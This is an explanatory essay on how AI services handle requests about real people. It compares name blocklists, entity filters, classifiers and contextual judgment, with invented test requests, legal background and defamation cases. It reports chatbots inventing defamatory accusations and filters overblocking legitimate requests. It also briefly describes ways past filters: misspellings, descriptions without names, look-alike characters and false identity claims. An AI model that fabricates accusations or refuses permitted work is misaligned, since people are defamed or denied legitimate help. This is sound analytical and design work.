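# Keyword blocking and contextual judgment in AI requests about real people

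## How AI systems check requests about real people

AI systems that write text, draw pictures or search the web receive many requests about real people, such as for a summary of a politician's record or a neighbour's address. The companies that run these systems refuse some of the requests, since a convincing fake photograph can ruin someone's reputation and an address can help a stalker find them. Software makes nearly all of these decisions because human reviewers couldn't read every message before the system responds.

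The crudest method is to stop or change any request or answer that contains a name or keyword on a stored list, regardless of what the user wants. A rule of this kind apparently caused ChatGPT to break off mid-answer at a handful of names in 2024. The main alternative is contextual judgment, in which a model weighs who the person is, what the user is asking for and why, and the likely effect. Some developers also let the person depicted object in advance or, under stricter rules, require that person's consent first. Most products mix these methods, so two users may get the same refusal from different methods.

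Suppose a user asks for a cartoon of Senator Dana Whitlock, an invented American politician, as a snail dragging the federal budget uphill. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells filters to companies that build on AI models, and its *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order in which they run. The filters first check the prompt, all at once to save time. If one finds a violation, the user gets a message the company wrote in advance, and the system discards the call to the main model. If the prompt passes, the model answers, and the filters check the answer and can replace it with a stock message or mask parts of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a similar order for pictures.

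### The check on the prompt

A name list works by comparing characters. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that holds up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each and looks for exact matches in prompts and answers. AWS suggests it for swear words and competitors' names, but customers can also add people's names. If "Dana Whitlock" is on the list, the filter blocks the cartoon request, along with a request from a nurse called Dana Whitlock who includes her name when asking for help with a job application. It doesn't block a request that spells the surname "Whitlok" or refers to "the senator who chairs the budget committee".

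A named-entity filter looks for anything that reads like a person's name and applies one rule to every match, so it needs no list of names. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter of this type for personally identifiable information (PII), with separate categories for details such as names, street addresses and phone numbers. The customer chooses whether the filter blocks the whole message when it detects a name or replaces the name with a placeholder. Detection is probabilistic and depends on the surrounding words. For example, the filter should treat "John Doe Organization" as an organisation. AWS advises against giving the filter single words or short phrases because it works better with more context.

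That dependence on context makes the protection uneven. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models on short texts containing about 12,000 real but unusual names, each one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a mineral, a syndrome or a bacterium. Eleven of the models found at least 96 per cent of 200 popular American first names used for comparison, but they did far worse on the unusual names. GPT-5 found 72 per cent of these overall and only 12 per cent of those resembling minerals, such as the surname Adomite, which is close to "adamite". A model could also recognise a name in one sentence and miss it in another. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous sentences. Human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a sample of the hard names, and newer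 models generally did better than older ones. A filter would rarely miss "Senator Dana Whitlock" in a plain sentence, but it gives less protection to someone with a rarer name in a sentence with fewer clues.

Even a perfect name detector would show only that a text contains a name. Identifying the person requires entity linking, which *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (2025) splits into two steps. The first finds the mentions in a text, and the second uses the context to match each mention to one entry in a database of known people, places and organisations. The second step could distinguish a senator from a nurse with the same name, but only if the text contains a clue and the database has an entry for the right person, and most nurses have no entry.

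Companies' published documentation rarely makes clear which of these steps a filter performs. Google Cloud lists a "celebrity" filter for its image models that checks both the prompt and the generated image, with a separate error code for each. In a forum post, *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer reported that a request for a close-up of "John Smith", with short brown hair and a sharp suit, returned the code that Google now lists for a celebrity in the prompt. Many people share that name, including some famous ones. One complaint is not enough to establish how often this happens, or even that the name triggered the filter, but the result is consistent with software that stops at the first step.

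A safety classifier, a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or not under a written policy, can consider more than keywords. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train traditional classifiers on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier infers a boundary from these examples without reading the policy, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. If the examples contain many forbidden pictures of politicians and few harmless cartoons of them, the classifier may well learn to flag content just because it involves a politician.

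The newer kind of classifier receives the policy together with the message or the whole conversation, and reasons about how the policy applies. Its developer can therefore write "allow obvious caricature of office-holders" in the policy and see the effect at once. This method uses more computing power and takes longer. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only what they flag to the reasoning model, but in some launches safety reasoning has still taken as much as 16 per cent of total computing power. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than one that reasons from the policy.

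### The model's own decision

If the cartoon request passes the filters, it reaches the model that would carry it out, which may also refuse. Developers produce this trained refusal by rewarding the model, after its main training, for turning down certain requests. OpenAI now also trains its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, so that they can reason from the rules as well as relying on learned responses.

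The model has the most information of any stage in the checking process. It has the conversation so far, any files the user attached and a broad knowledge of public life, enough to connect "the senator who chairs the budget committee" with a particular person. Unlike a filter, it can also ask what the picture is for or offer a caricature instead of a photograph. However, it cannot check the user's story. For example, a user who claims to be Dana Whitlock the nurse may be her former husband.

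Instead of refusing a request, a system can automatically reword it before it reaches the image generator, which is called prompt rewriting. If this step removed names, a request for a cartoon of a named senator as a snail in a suit would become a request for "a snail in a suit". The user would get a competent cartoon that doesn't depict the senator, and might not learn why.

Trained refusals are also harder to count than filter blocks. When a Google filter blocks a prompt or a picture, the developer's software receives a specific reason. A model that declines a request itself usually writes a polite sentence, and the software receives the code STOP, the same code that marks an ordinary finished answer. A company that counts only blocked requests will miss these refusals.

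### The check on the output

The last check applies to the model's output. For text, the name list and the named-entity filter run again, and they may catch names that the user never typed, such as the name in an answer to "Who chairs the budget committee?"

Checking the model's answer matters most when the model can look things up. AWS warns that its sensitive-information filter does not examine the search terms a model sends to an outside tool or the results the tool returns. If someone asks for a nurse's home address and the filter allows the prompt, the model could search for the address and read it without triggering the filter. The filter could next detect the address when it appears in the answer.

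Image generators need other checks, because a list of blocked names cannot detect a face in a picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that, in testing, an early version of the 2023 image generator sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt had not named, and the company added a classifier to remove such pictures after the model had made them. For *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) at Sony AI wrote 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and logos. A third of the prompts name the subject and the rest only describe it. All eleven commercial systems tested refused some of the prompts, at very different rates, and all still readily produced recognisable subjects. The researchers could not tell from outside which check had caused a refusal, so they counted all refusals as one outcome.

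A classifier that examines only the picture may recognise the senator's likeness and the handcuffs, but it can't always tell what the picture is for. A still for a television drama can look identical to a forgery meant to swing an election. The prompt shows which one the user wants only if the user said so.

### Two kinds of error

A system can fail by refusing what its policy allows, which is overblocking, or by fulfilling what its policy forbids, which is underblocking. Each has its own rate:

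- overblocking rate = allowed requests refused ÷ all allowed requests
- underblocking rate = forbidden requests fulfilled ÷ all forbidden requests

The overblocking rate is the share of allowed requests that a system refuses, and the underblocking rate is the share of forbidden requests that it lets through. Mixing up these denominators causes much confusion. For example, a system might receive 10,000 requests about real people, of which 9,900 are allowed and 100 are forbidden. With an overblocking rate of 2 per cent and an underblocking rate of 20 per cent, it wrongly refuses 198 requests, rightly refuses 80 and lets 20 forbidden ones through. About seven in ten of its refusals are mistakes, despite the low overblocking rate, because allowed requests are so much more common.

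The refusal rate, the share of all requests that the system refuses, is 2.8 per cent in this example. It would still be 2.8 per cent if all 278 refused requests had been harmless. The rate is of little use until someone has decided which requests should have been refused, and a test made up only of forbidden requests cannot detect overblocking.

### News, public figures, satire and consent

Both rates depend on a policy that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden, which is hard to do when the requests involve real people. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, acknowledged in a post quoted by BGR that the lines blur between news, satire and the interests of the person depicted. American courts have worked on where to draw those lines for sixty years, and most of the terms they use come from three Supreme Court rulings.

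In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over an advertisement that contained errors about how the police had treated civil rights protesters. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a public official cannot win damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule protects honest mistakes because people who fear ruin over every error will stop discussing the government. An AI summary that gets one of a senator's votes wrong is that kind of mistake. A user who asks for a fake photograph to pass off as real shows in the prompt that they know it is false. The advertisement never named the commissioner, and the Court found too little in it to connect the criticism to him, so courts were already deciding who counts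 as depicted before name filters existed.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set out who counts as a public figure. A magazine had called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a communist after he took a case against a policeman. The Court treated him as a private person, who has to prove less in a libel suit than an official does. It reasoned that public figures can usually answer back through the press and have mostly chosen the exposure. Some people are famous enough to be public figures for all purposes, while others are public figures only for one controversy they have entered. A name alone therefore can't show whether someone is a public figure on a given subject. If Dana Whitlock the nurse led a public campaign over hospital staffing, her statements on staffing would be open to harsh criticism, but her home life would not.

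The leading case on satire is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take it for fact but still awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, ruling that a public figure cannot recover damages for such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The test was whether a reasonable person would believe the parody, however cruel it was. This is why a snail cartoon and a photorealistic image of an arrest belong in different categories even when both are meant to hurt.

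These rulings did not depend on consent, and Falwell had not given his. Consent matters more when a picture is sexual or is used to sell something. Many American states give people a right of publicity, which is control over the commercial use of their name and likeness. AI products handle consent through an opt-out list of people who have objected, or through opt-in consent, under which nobody may appear without agreeing first. Neither gives a filter much information about private agreements. For example, a singer may have licensed her face to an advertiser, but a filter cannot detect that from the image.

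The three rulings limit the damages a court can make a speaker pay. They do not require a company to draw anything, so a product's policy may forbid cartoons that the law protects. European courts favor the speaker less. They weigh free expression against respect for private life case by case, so a politician can sometimes win a suit there that would fail in the United States.

### Eight requests

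The following requests are invented, as are both women. The set illustrates and measures nothing. Under a policy that follows the ideas above, a system should fulfil the first four:

1. "Summarise how Senator Dana Whitlock voted this year."
2. "Write a satirical limerick about Senator Dana Whitlock and her endless speeches."
3. "Draw an obvious cartoon of Senator Dana Whitlock as a snail dragging the federal budget."
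4. "I'm Dana Whitlock, a nurse. Write a cover letter for my application to a children's ward."

It should refuse the other four:

5. "Make a realistic photograph of Senator Dana Whitlock under arrest. I'm going to post it as real."
6. "Make a sexual image of Senator Dana Whitlock."
7. "Find the home address of Dana Whitlock, the nurse."
8. "Make a realistic photograph of the senator who chairs the budget committee, the tall one with the silver bob, under arrest. I'm going to post it as real."

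Requests 5 and 8 are a matched pair, meaning they differ in only one respect. In one the user gives the person's name, and in the other a description.

If "Dana Whitlock" is on a name list and every other check is off, the system refuses requests 1 to 7, including all four allowed requests, and fulfils request 8, one of the four forbidden ones. If the name is removed from the list, the system fulfils all eight. A named-entity filter set to block gives the same result as the list, but nobody has to add the name. If the filter is set to mask, it returns the nurse's cover letter with a placeholder where her name should be. A filter for street addresses does better on request 7, but it would also remove the nurse's own address from the top of her letter.

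A classifier or a model that applies the policy can sort all eight requests correctly from their text alone. Request 8 is easier than it looks because the user admits the deception, and the policy can forbid presenting a fake arrest as real, regardless of who the senator is. Without that admission, the model would have to recognise a real senator from a description of their job and haircut, then guess what the picture was for.

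## The case for blocking by name

An exact match on Dana Whitlock's name wrongly blocks all four allowed requests and still misses request 8, which describes the senator without naming her. Companies use name lists anyway, and some of their reasons are good.

Much depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that a share *p* of the requests containing a name are forbidden, that fulfilling a forbidden request does harm *H*, and that refusing an allowed one has a cost *C*. Blocking the name is better than having no check at all when

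*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If one request in a hundred is forbidden, blocking is justified only when fulfilling that request would do more than 99 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. If one in five is forbidden, the threshold drops to four times. A convincing photograph of a candidate's arrest, released two days before an election, might do enough damage to meet either threshold because nobody could correct it in time. Both *p* and *H* can fall sharply after the vote, so a block that was justified in October may no longer be justified in December. The formula compares blocking only with doing nothing. A method that could reliably tell the requests apart would avoid most of the damage from both forbidden images and wrongful refusals.

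### What the operator gains

Matching names exactly takes about as little computing power as any check a company can run. Standard search algorithms can look for thousands of names in a single pass through a text, so a longer list hardly delays the answer. A reasoning classifier needs far more computing power because it runs a language model on every message.

String matching is also predictable. It gives the same answer to the same text until someone edits the list, whereas a model may refuse a request one day and fulfil it the next, particularly after an update. Users can't argue their way past a string match either. Explaining that the arrest photograph is for a film can influence a model's decision, but it has no effect on a string match. An operator who expects many dishonest users may reasonably prefer that, even though it also blocks honest film-makers.

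When a complaint arrives, an employee can add a name to a blocklist within minutes. Correcting the model is much harder, because a language model doesn't keep what it has learned about a person in a single record that someone can delete. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that hard-coding a block, as OpenAI apparently did for a few names in ChatGPT, may be the least costly way to avoid nuisance legal threats, though it describes the practice as neither sustainable nor sensible.

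Auditors inside the company can read a list line by line, and a well-kept list would record who asked for each entry, when and why. Nobody can inspect the weights of a neural network that way. Outsiders gain much less, because a company can keep its list secret, and users found ChatGPT's blocked names by triggering the blocks.

### From exact match to prompt rewriting

Several of the list's failures come from crude matching, and better techniques repair some of them at a price.

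Exact matching takes almost no computing power, but someone has to maintain the list and decide whether to add "Senator Whitlock", "D. Whitlock" and the versions of her name in other alphabets. Requests that use a version missing from the list get through. Shorter entries catch more versions but cause more false matches. For example, listing "Whitlock" alone would block requests about everyone with that surname.

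Normalising the text before the comparison helps with spelling. The software converts everything to lower case, strips accents and stray punctuation, and replaces look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" that a user has slipped into "Dana". It can also accept near misses by counting the single-character changes that separate two strings, known as the edit distance. "Dana Whitlok" is one change away from the listed name "Dana Whitlock", so a tolerance of one catches it. But "Dan Whitlock" is also one change away, and he may be someone else. The problem is worst for short names. "Li Wei" is a common Chinese name, and "Li Mei" and "Li Wen" each differ from it by one letter, so a tolerance that causes few false matches among long European names could match many unrelated people.

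A named-entity filter can protect people whom nobody thought to list, such as the nurse. But it requires running a recognition model on each message, and it treats senators and nurses alike.

A filter's protection also varies with the name. A model recognizes a name only if it appeared often enough in the training data, so people whose names are rare in English text probably get less protection from an English-language filter. The gap Pham and colleagues found between popular and rare names doesn't directly measure differences between ethnic groups, though.

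Entity linking tries to identify which Dana Whitlock the user means. If only the senator is on the list, it would let the nurse's cover letter through because the word "nurse" indicates a different person. For the same reason, it would let through request 7, in which a stranger asks for the nurse's home address. Exact matching blocked that request only because the nurse shares the senator's name, so more accurate identification removes this accidental protection.

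Request 8 contains no name, so a linker that starts from names misses it. A more advanced linker could identify "the senator who chairs the budget committee" if it had a current database of committee posts. Both versions would still block the summary, the limerick and the cartoon, because those requests really are about the senator and the software can't tell from her identity whether a request is acceptable.

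| Technique, with only the senator listed | Requests stopped | Overblocked | Underblocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1–7 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Match after normalising spelling | 1–7 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Named-entity filter set to block (uses no list) | 1–7 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Entity linking from names | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Entity linking that also resolves descriptions | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

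The linking rows depend on the software identifying everyone correctly, but a bare request for "a limerick about Dana Whitlock" doesn't show which Dana Whitlock the user means. The operator would then have to either treat every unclear request as being about the senator, which brings back the namesake problem, or let unclear requests through.

Prompt rewriting removes the name instead of refusing the request. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) recorded how OpenAI's image service did this in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. They turned news headlines into 400 prompts about eight American politicians and sent them to the service every week from August to November. One prompt asked for a photograph of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, "passionately campaigning across the country". The service replaced his name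 with "a Caucasian male politician". Only 1 per cent of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name, and in most of those the service had treated J.D. Vance's surname as a first name, as in "a man named Vance".

Rewriting is gentler than refusing, since the user still gets a picture, but without the politician. But the developer has to run a language model on each prompt, and the user may get something useless, such as a political cartoon of no recognizable politician. A realistic photograph of an invented politician in handcuffs could still deceive people if the user adds a real senator's name in a caption. Removing names also doesn't help with Request 8, which contains none. OpenAI returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture, so developers could see the change, but they couldn't switch the rewriting off.

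### Who blocks by name

OpenAI has published the largest count of refusals about named people. In a post on the 2024 elections, OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the US vote, or roughly 8,000 a day. The company presented the refusals as protection against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. It did not specify whether a name list, a classifier or the model itself had made them. However, ChatGPT was to refuse images of real people, including politicians, whatever the user's purpose, which is the kind of rule that a name list enforces.

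The figure shows how many people wanted such pictures, but not how many forgeries the rule prevented. OpenAI didn't say how many of the 250,000 refused requests were jokes, school projects or attempts at deception. Refusing them all was correct under a policy that forbids every image of a candidate, but a large share of the refusals might have been mistakes under one that allows obvious caricature.

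The rule's narrow scope is a point in its favour. A name list that applies only to image requests would not block the senator's vote summary or the limerick. Of the eight requests, it would stop the cartoon, the fake arrest and the sexual image, so it would wrongly block one of the four acceptable requests instead of all four. It would also miss two of the four forbidden requests, including the search for the nurse's address, and leave them to other checks.

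Adobe applies a similar rule to images that photographers and artists offer for licensing through its Adobe Stock library. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars contributors from using the names of real known people in the titles, keywords or prompts of AI-generated work. The policy makes an exception for photographs, illustrations and vector drawings submitted as "illustrative editorial" content, where a real person's name may be relevant, but not for generative AI.

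A stock library has a better argument for ignoring purpose than a chatbot does, because it sells the same picture to many customers and nobody knows at upload how they will use it. A cartoon of Senator Whitlock could illustrate a newspaper column or appear in an advertisement she never approved. Adobe's rule is also easy for contributors to follow. It forbids references to real known people as well as their names, although software that only compares spellings would miss many of those references.

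Voice-cloning companies apply the same idea to voices. In 2024 ElevenLabs announced a set of "no-go voices" that customers may not clone, beginning with those of candidates in the American and British elections. A check on the voice itself would not block people who only share a protected person's name, though it could block people who sound like that person.

### The fear of defamation suits

A chatbot can also invent an accusation against someone the user never meant to harm, and the company may be sued for it. Three American cases show how far that risk justifies blocking names.

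Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, sued OpenAI in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and after several failed attempts ChatGPT produced a fictitious account in which Walters had embezzled money. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the answer as factual, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he couldn't prove any damages he was entitled to recover.

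The facts favoured OpenAI heavily. Only one person saw the claim, he knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, and he worked out that it was false before acting on it. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak for others to learn much from it. He notes that the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors, and that this kind of lawsuit has no future if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubts that they are. He told Parvini (2025), in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*, that a blanket disclaimer "doesn't fix everything" and that nothing puts AI output categorically beyond the reach of defamation law.

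A name list would have helped Walters only if someone had added him before the journalist's conversation. These lists are reactive, and their legal value begins with the first complaint. Under the actual-malice rule, a company that makes an honest mistake about a public figure is in a much stronger position than one that repeats a claim after receiving proof that it is false. Blocking the name stops the repetition while engineers look for the cause.

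Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta shows what can happen when a company blocks a name too late and incompletely. Starbuck, a conservative activist, learned in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was linking him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he was at home in Tennessee during the attack. According to the complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), his lawyer wrote to Meta the day he found out, and Meta's lawyer replied three days later that an investigation was under way. Around the time of that reply, the chatbot was still telling other people that he had entered the Capitol and filmed inside. The complaint alleges that this went on for months before Meta "fixed" the problem by removing his name from the chatbot's written answers.

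The complaint also says that in April 2025 a new voice feature in Meta's apps claimed that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the riot, and suggested that the authorities should consider removing his parental rights. If that account is right, Meta had suppressed his name in one product while another kept producing false claims about him. Starbuck said publicly that Meta had "blacklisted" him, and that this failed partly because Meta still showed his name in news stories, where users could ask the chatbot for more information. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised and, as Parvini reports, conceded that the company's fix hadn't addressed the underlying problem.

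Starbuck had asked for more than $5 million. The two sides settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and false answers in its AI. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Meta wouldn't discuss any financial terms. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether suppressing a name limits a company's liability.

Starbuck then sued Google over its earlier chatbot, Bard, which he says spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. Leonard (2026) reports in *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* that the judge called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents at this early stage and left the new questions for later. Google is also contesting a German ruling that holds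 it liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

Because the law is so unsettled, a company's lawyers have good reason to want a block they can switch on the day a legal complaint arrives. The block has to cover every product that could produce the disputed claim, and it should have an end date because it also suppresses true statements about the person. Companies may be slow to lift a block because a lawsuit would cost them money, while refusals mostly affect users and people who share the name, who rarely complain to anyone who can change the list of blocked names.

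### Keyword lists in China's national standard

Chinese authorities go further and write keywords into a national standard. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion and supports their registration with the authorities. Its main text requires providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. For models that run on a user's device, it requires technologies such as keyword libraries to review the output.

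An appendix of reference methods calls for a keyword library that is updated at least once a week and contains at least 10,000 keywords, which is also the most that AWS's word filter can hold. The library has to cover 17 kinds of risk in two groups. The first group, content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, needs at least 200 keywords for each risk. The second, discrimination, needs at least 100 for each.

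The keyword library doesn't have to cover unauthorised use of someone's likeness, defamation or invasion of privacy, which belong to another group of risks. For those harms, the appendix relies on classification models and test questions covering all 31 risks in the standard. Keywords are therefore used mainly for political control and for policing discriminatory content, and the library does little for people who object to being depicted. A provider may well list the names of political figures, but the standard sets categories and quantities and lets the provider choose the words.

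The standard also limits overblocking. It requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. To test this, the appendix calls for two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank covers subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Many of these subjects are close to the forbidden ones, so a filter that blocked every sensitive word would do badly on the second bank.

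Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model should correctly refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and wrongly refuse at most 5 per cent of the second. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

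A provider could hardly meet both of the standard's limits with keywords alone. On the eight requests about Dana Whitlock, the exact match refuses 75 per cent of the forbidden requests, but the standard requires at least 95 per cent. It also refuses all of the allowed requests, and the standard permits refusing at most 5 per cent of them.

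## The case for letting the model judge the context

Keywords can't reliably separate allowed requests from forbidden ones because both often contain the same words. A biography of Senator Whitlock, a joke about her and a smear against her would all include her name. The name may be enough to estimate how often requests about her cause trouble, but not to determine whether a particular request will.

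The inequality that justified blocking can also be used to measure the benefit of reading requests more closely. Suppose 1,000 requests name the senator and 10 of them are forbidden. As before, blocking her name is worthwhile only if granting a forbidden request does more than 99 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. Now suppose a model picks out the seven requests for a realistic picture of her in disgrace: five forgeries, a prop for a film and an exercise for a class on fake news. Refusing all seven is worthwhile if a forgery does more than 0.4 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. Five of the other 993 requests are forbidden, so the threshold for refusing all of those rises to nearly 200 times. These numbers are invented, but any model that sorts requests better than chance will lower the threshold for the requests it picks out and raise it for the rest.

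### OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI made a version of this argument when it stopped refusing every picture of a politician. In March 2025 it launched image generation in GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new policy allowed pictures of famous people unless they opted out, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*. That week, Joanne Jang defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise effort to prevent real-world harm.

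Jang argues mainly that companies neglect the downsides of broad restrictions, which are the easiest to write and feel safest to the people who write them. She and her colleagues would catch themselves asking whether anyone really needed better memes when someone could use the same memes to hurt people. Jang thinks the question is unfair, because people shouldn't have to justify small, everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case. She also argues that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what other people may create, partly because users keep finding good uses that nobody at the company had imagined.

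A refusal can cause the offence it was meant to prevent. ChatGPT used to refuse requests such as "make this person heavier", and those refusals implied that being heavy was shameful. Jang wanted better ways to refuse harmful uses of swastikas without banning the symbol from history lessons. OpenAI kept stricter protections for minors.

In the post, OpenAI defends its own launch and gives no figures for overblocking or underblocking. The post also shows a limit to the company's confidence in judgment. OpenAI didn't want to decide which public figures were "important enough" for special treatment, so it let anyone its models could depict opt out. But any system that judges context has to decide who is a public figure, at least when someone asks for personal information.

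### Written rules that call for judgment

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It forbids them from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, a model should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

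In one of OpenAI's examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks a refusal on privacy grounds as a violation. The user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, which the model should not give. A name list would have to treat both requests alike because they are about the same person.

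In another example, a user wants to propose a business partnership to a fictional company called Acme and asks for the email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone who works there. The model should withhold the private details and suggest another way to approach the company. Refusing outright would be wrong, and so would scraping networking sites and guessing at email addresses.

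OpenAI allows more freedom with ridicule. By default, its models should avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals, but a user can override this. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to "roast" him, and the model should do it. Because he is asking for jokes about himself, this is an easier case than a limerick about a senator who hasn't consented.

Some rules are much firmer. For example, no developer or user can switch off the privacy rule. While exploring ways to let adults generate erotica, OpenAI promised "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. A company can therefore rely on judgment for most requests and still keep fixed bans where the harm is severe and legitimate uses are few.

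The examples come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers and questions with false premises, but mention no change to the privacy rules. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that readable rules give outsiders something concrete to examine and question. That partly answers the point that auditors can read a name list line by line. But readers still can't be sure how a model will apply the rules to a particular senator, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

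Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relies on judgment even more openly. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, the company acknowledges that fixed rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate. It still prefers to cultivate good judgment because rules can't anticipate every situation, and it reserves absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme harms, such as helping to build biological weapons. The constitution includes privacy among the values Claude should weigh, along with creative expression and access to information. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits customers from using Claude to violate people's privacy.

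Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so the constitution also says it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best for the whole group. Nearly everyone who wants a limerick about a senator is harmless, and the rest can do little damage with it. Most people asking for a nurse's home address may be harmless too, but a single stalker could do terrible damage with it, and the others can usually reach her some other way.

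### Six questions about a request

A model that applies rules like these has to answer six questions about a request that involves a real person.

1. Which person does the user mean? A title, a job, a place or an earlier message may settle it. If nothing does, the model can ask.
2. Is the person public or private, and in what role? As in *Gertz*, the answer can change with the subject, as it would for a nurse who campaigns on hospital staffing.
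3. What would the output assert? A voting summary makes factual claims, and a limerick mostly exaggerates. A realistic photograph of an arrest asserts that the arrest happened.
4. Would the likely audience take it as fact? This is close to the test in the *Falwell* case. The answer depends on the style of the picture, the caption and where the user plans to post it.
5. Is it sexual or threatening, or does it expose private data? These harms don't require anyone to be fooled. An obviously fake sexual image can still humiliate the person in it, and a home address is dangerous precisely when it is correct.
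6. What evidence is there that the person agreed? A permission that the company itself has recorded is good evidence. A sentence in the prompt is weak evidence.

The table applies these questions to the eight requests about the two Dana Whitlocks.

| Request | What decides it | Answer | What the model can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voting summary | An official's public conduct | Fulfil | Nothing important, if it can look up the votes |
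| 2. Limerick | Exaggeration about public speeches | Fulfil | Nothing important |
| 3. Snail cartoon | Nobody would take it as fact | Fulfil | Where the user will post it |
| 4. Nurse's cover letter | Little harm even if the user is lying | Fulfil | That the user is Dana Whitlock |
| 5. Arrest photograph, senator named | The user plans to deceive people | Refuse | Whether she has in fact been arrested |
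| 6. Sexual image | No reliable evidence of consent | Refuse | Any claim that she agreed |
| 7. Nurse's home address | Private data about a private person | Refuse | Why the user wants it |
| 8. Arrest photograph, senator described | The user plans to deceive people | Refuse | Which senator the user means |

The gaps in the model's knowledge make no difference for requests 5 and 8. Even if police had arrested the senator that morning, passing off a generated picture as a photograph of the event would still deceive people.

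An address filter may strip the nurse's own address from her draft cover letter, whereas a model that judges the context can protect privacy with less disruption. OpenAI lets its models edit, translate or reformat sensitive material the user has supplied, as long as they add nothing forbidden, and tells them to assume the user has the right to share it. The nurse already had the address, so returning it to her adds very little risk.

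### "I am the senator"

A user could add "I am the senator" to any of the forbidden requests about her. That claim is evidence only to the extent that honest users make it more often than dishonest ones, and dishonest users will make it too once they learn that it works.

OpenAI follows the same reasoning on political persuasion. Its models may not write political messages designed to manipulate a particular person. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about how to vote. The model should give him general arguments but not tailor a pitch to his life, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

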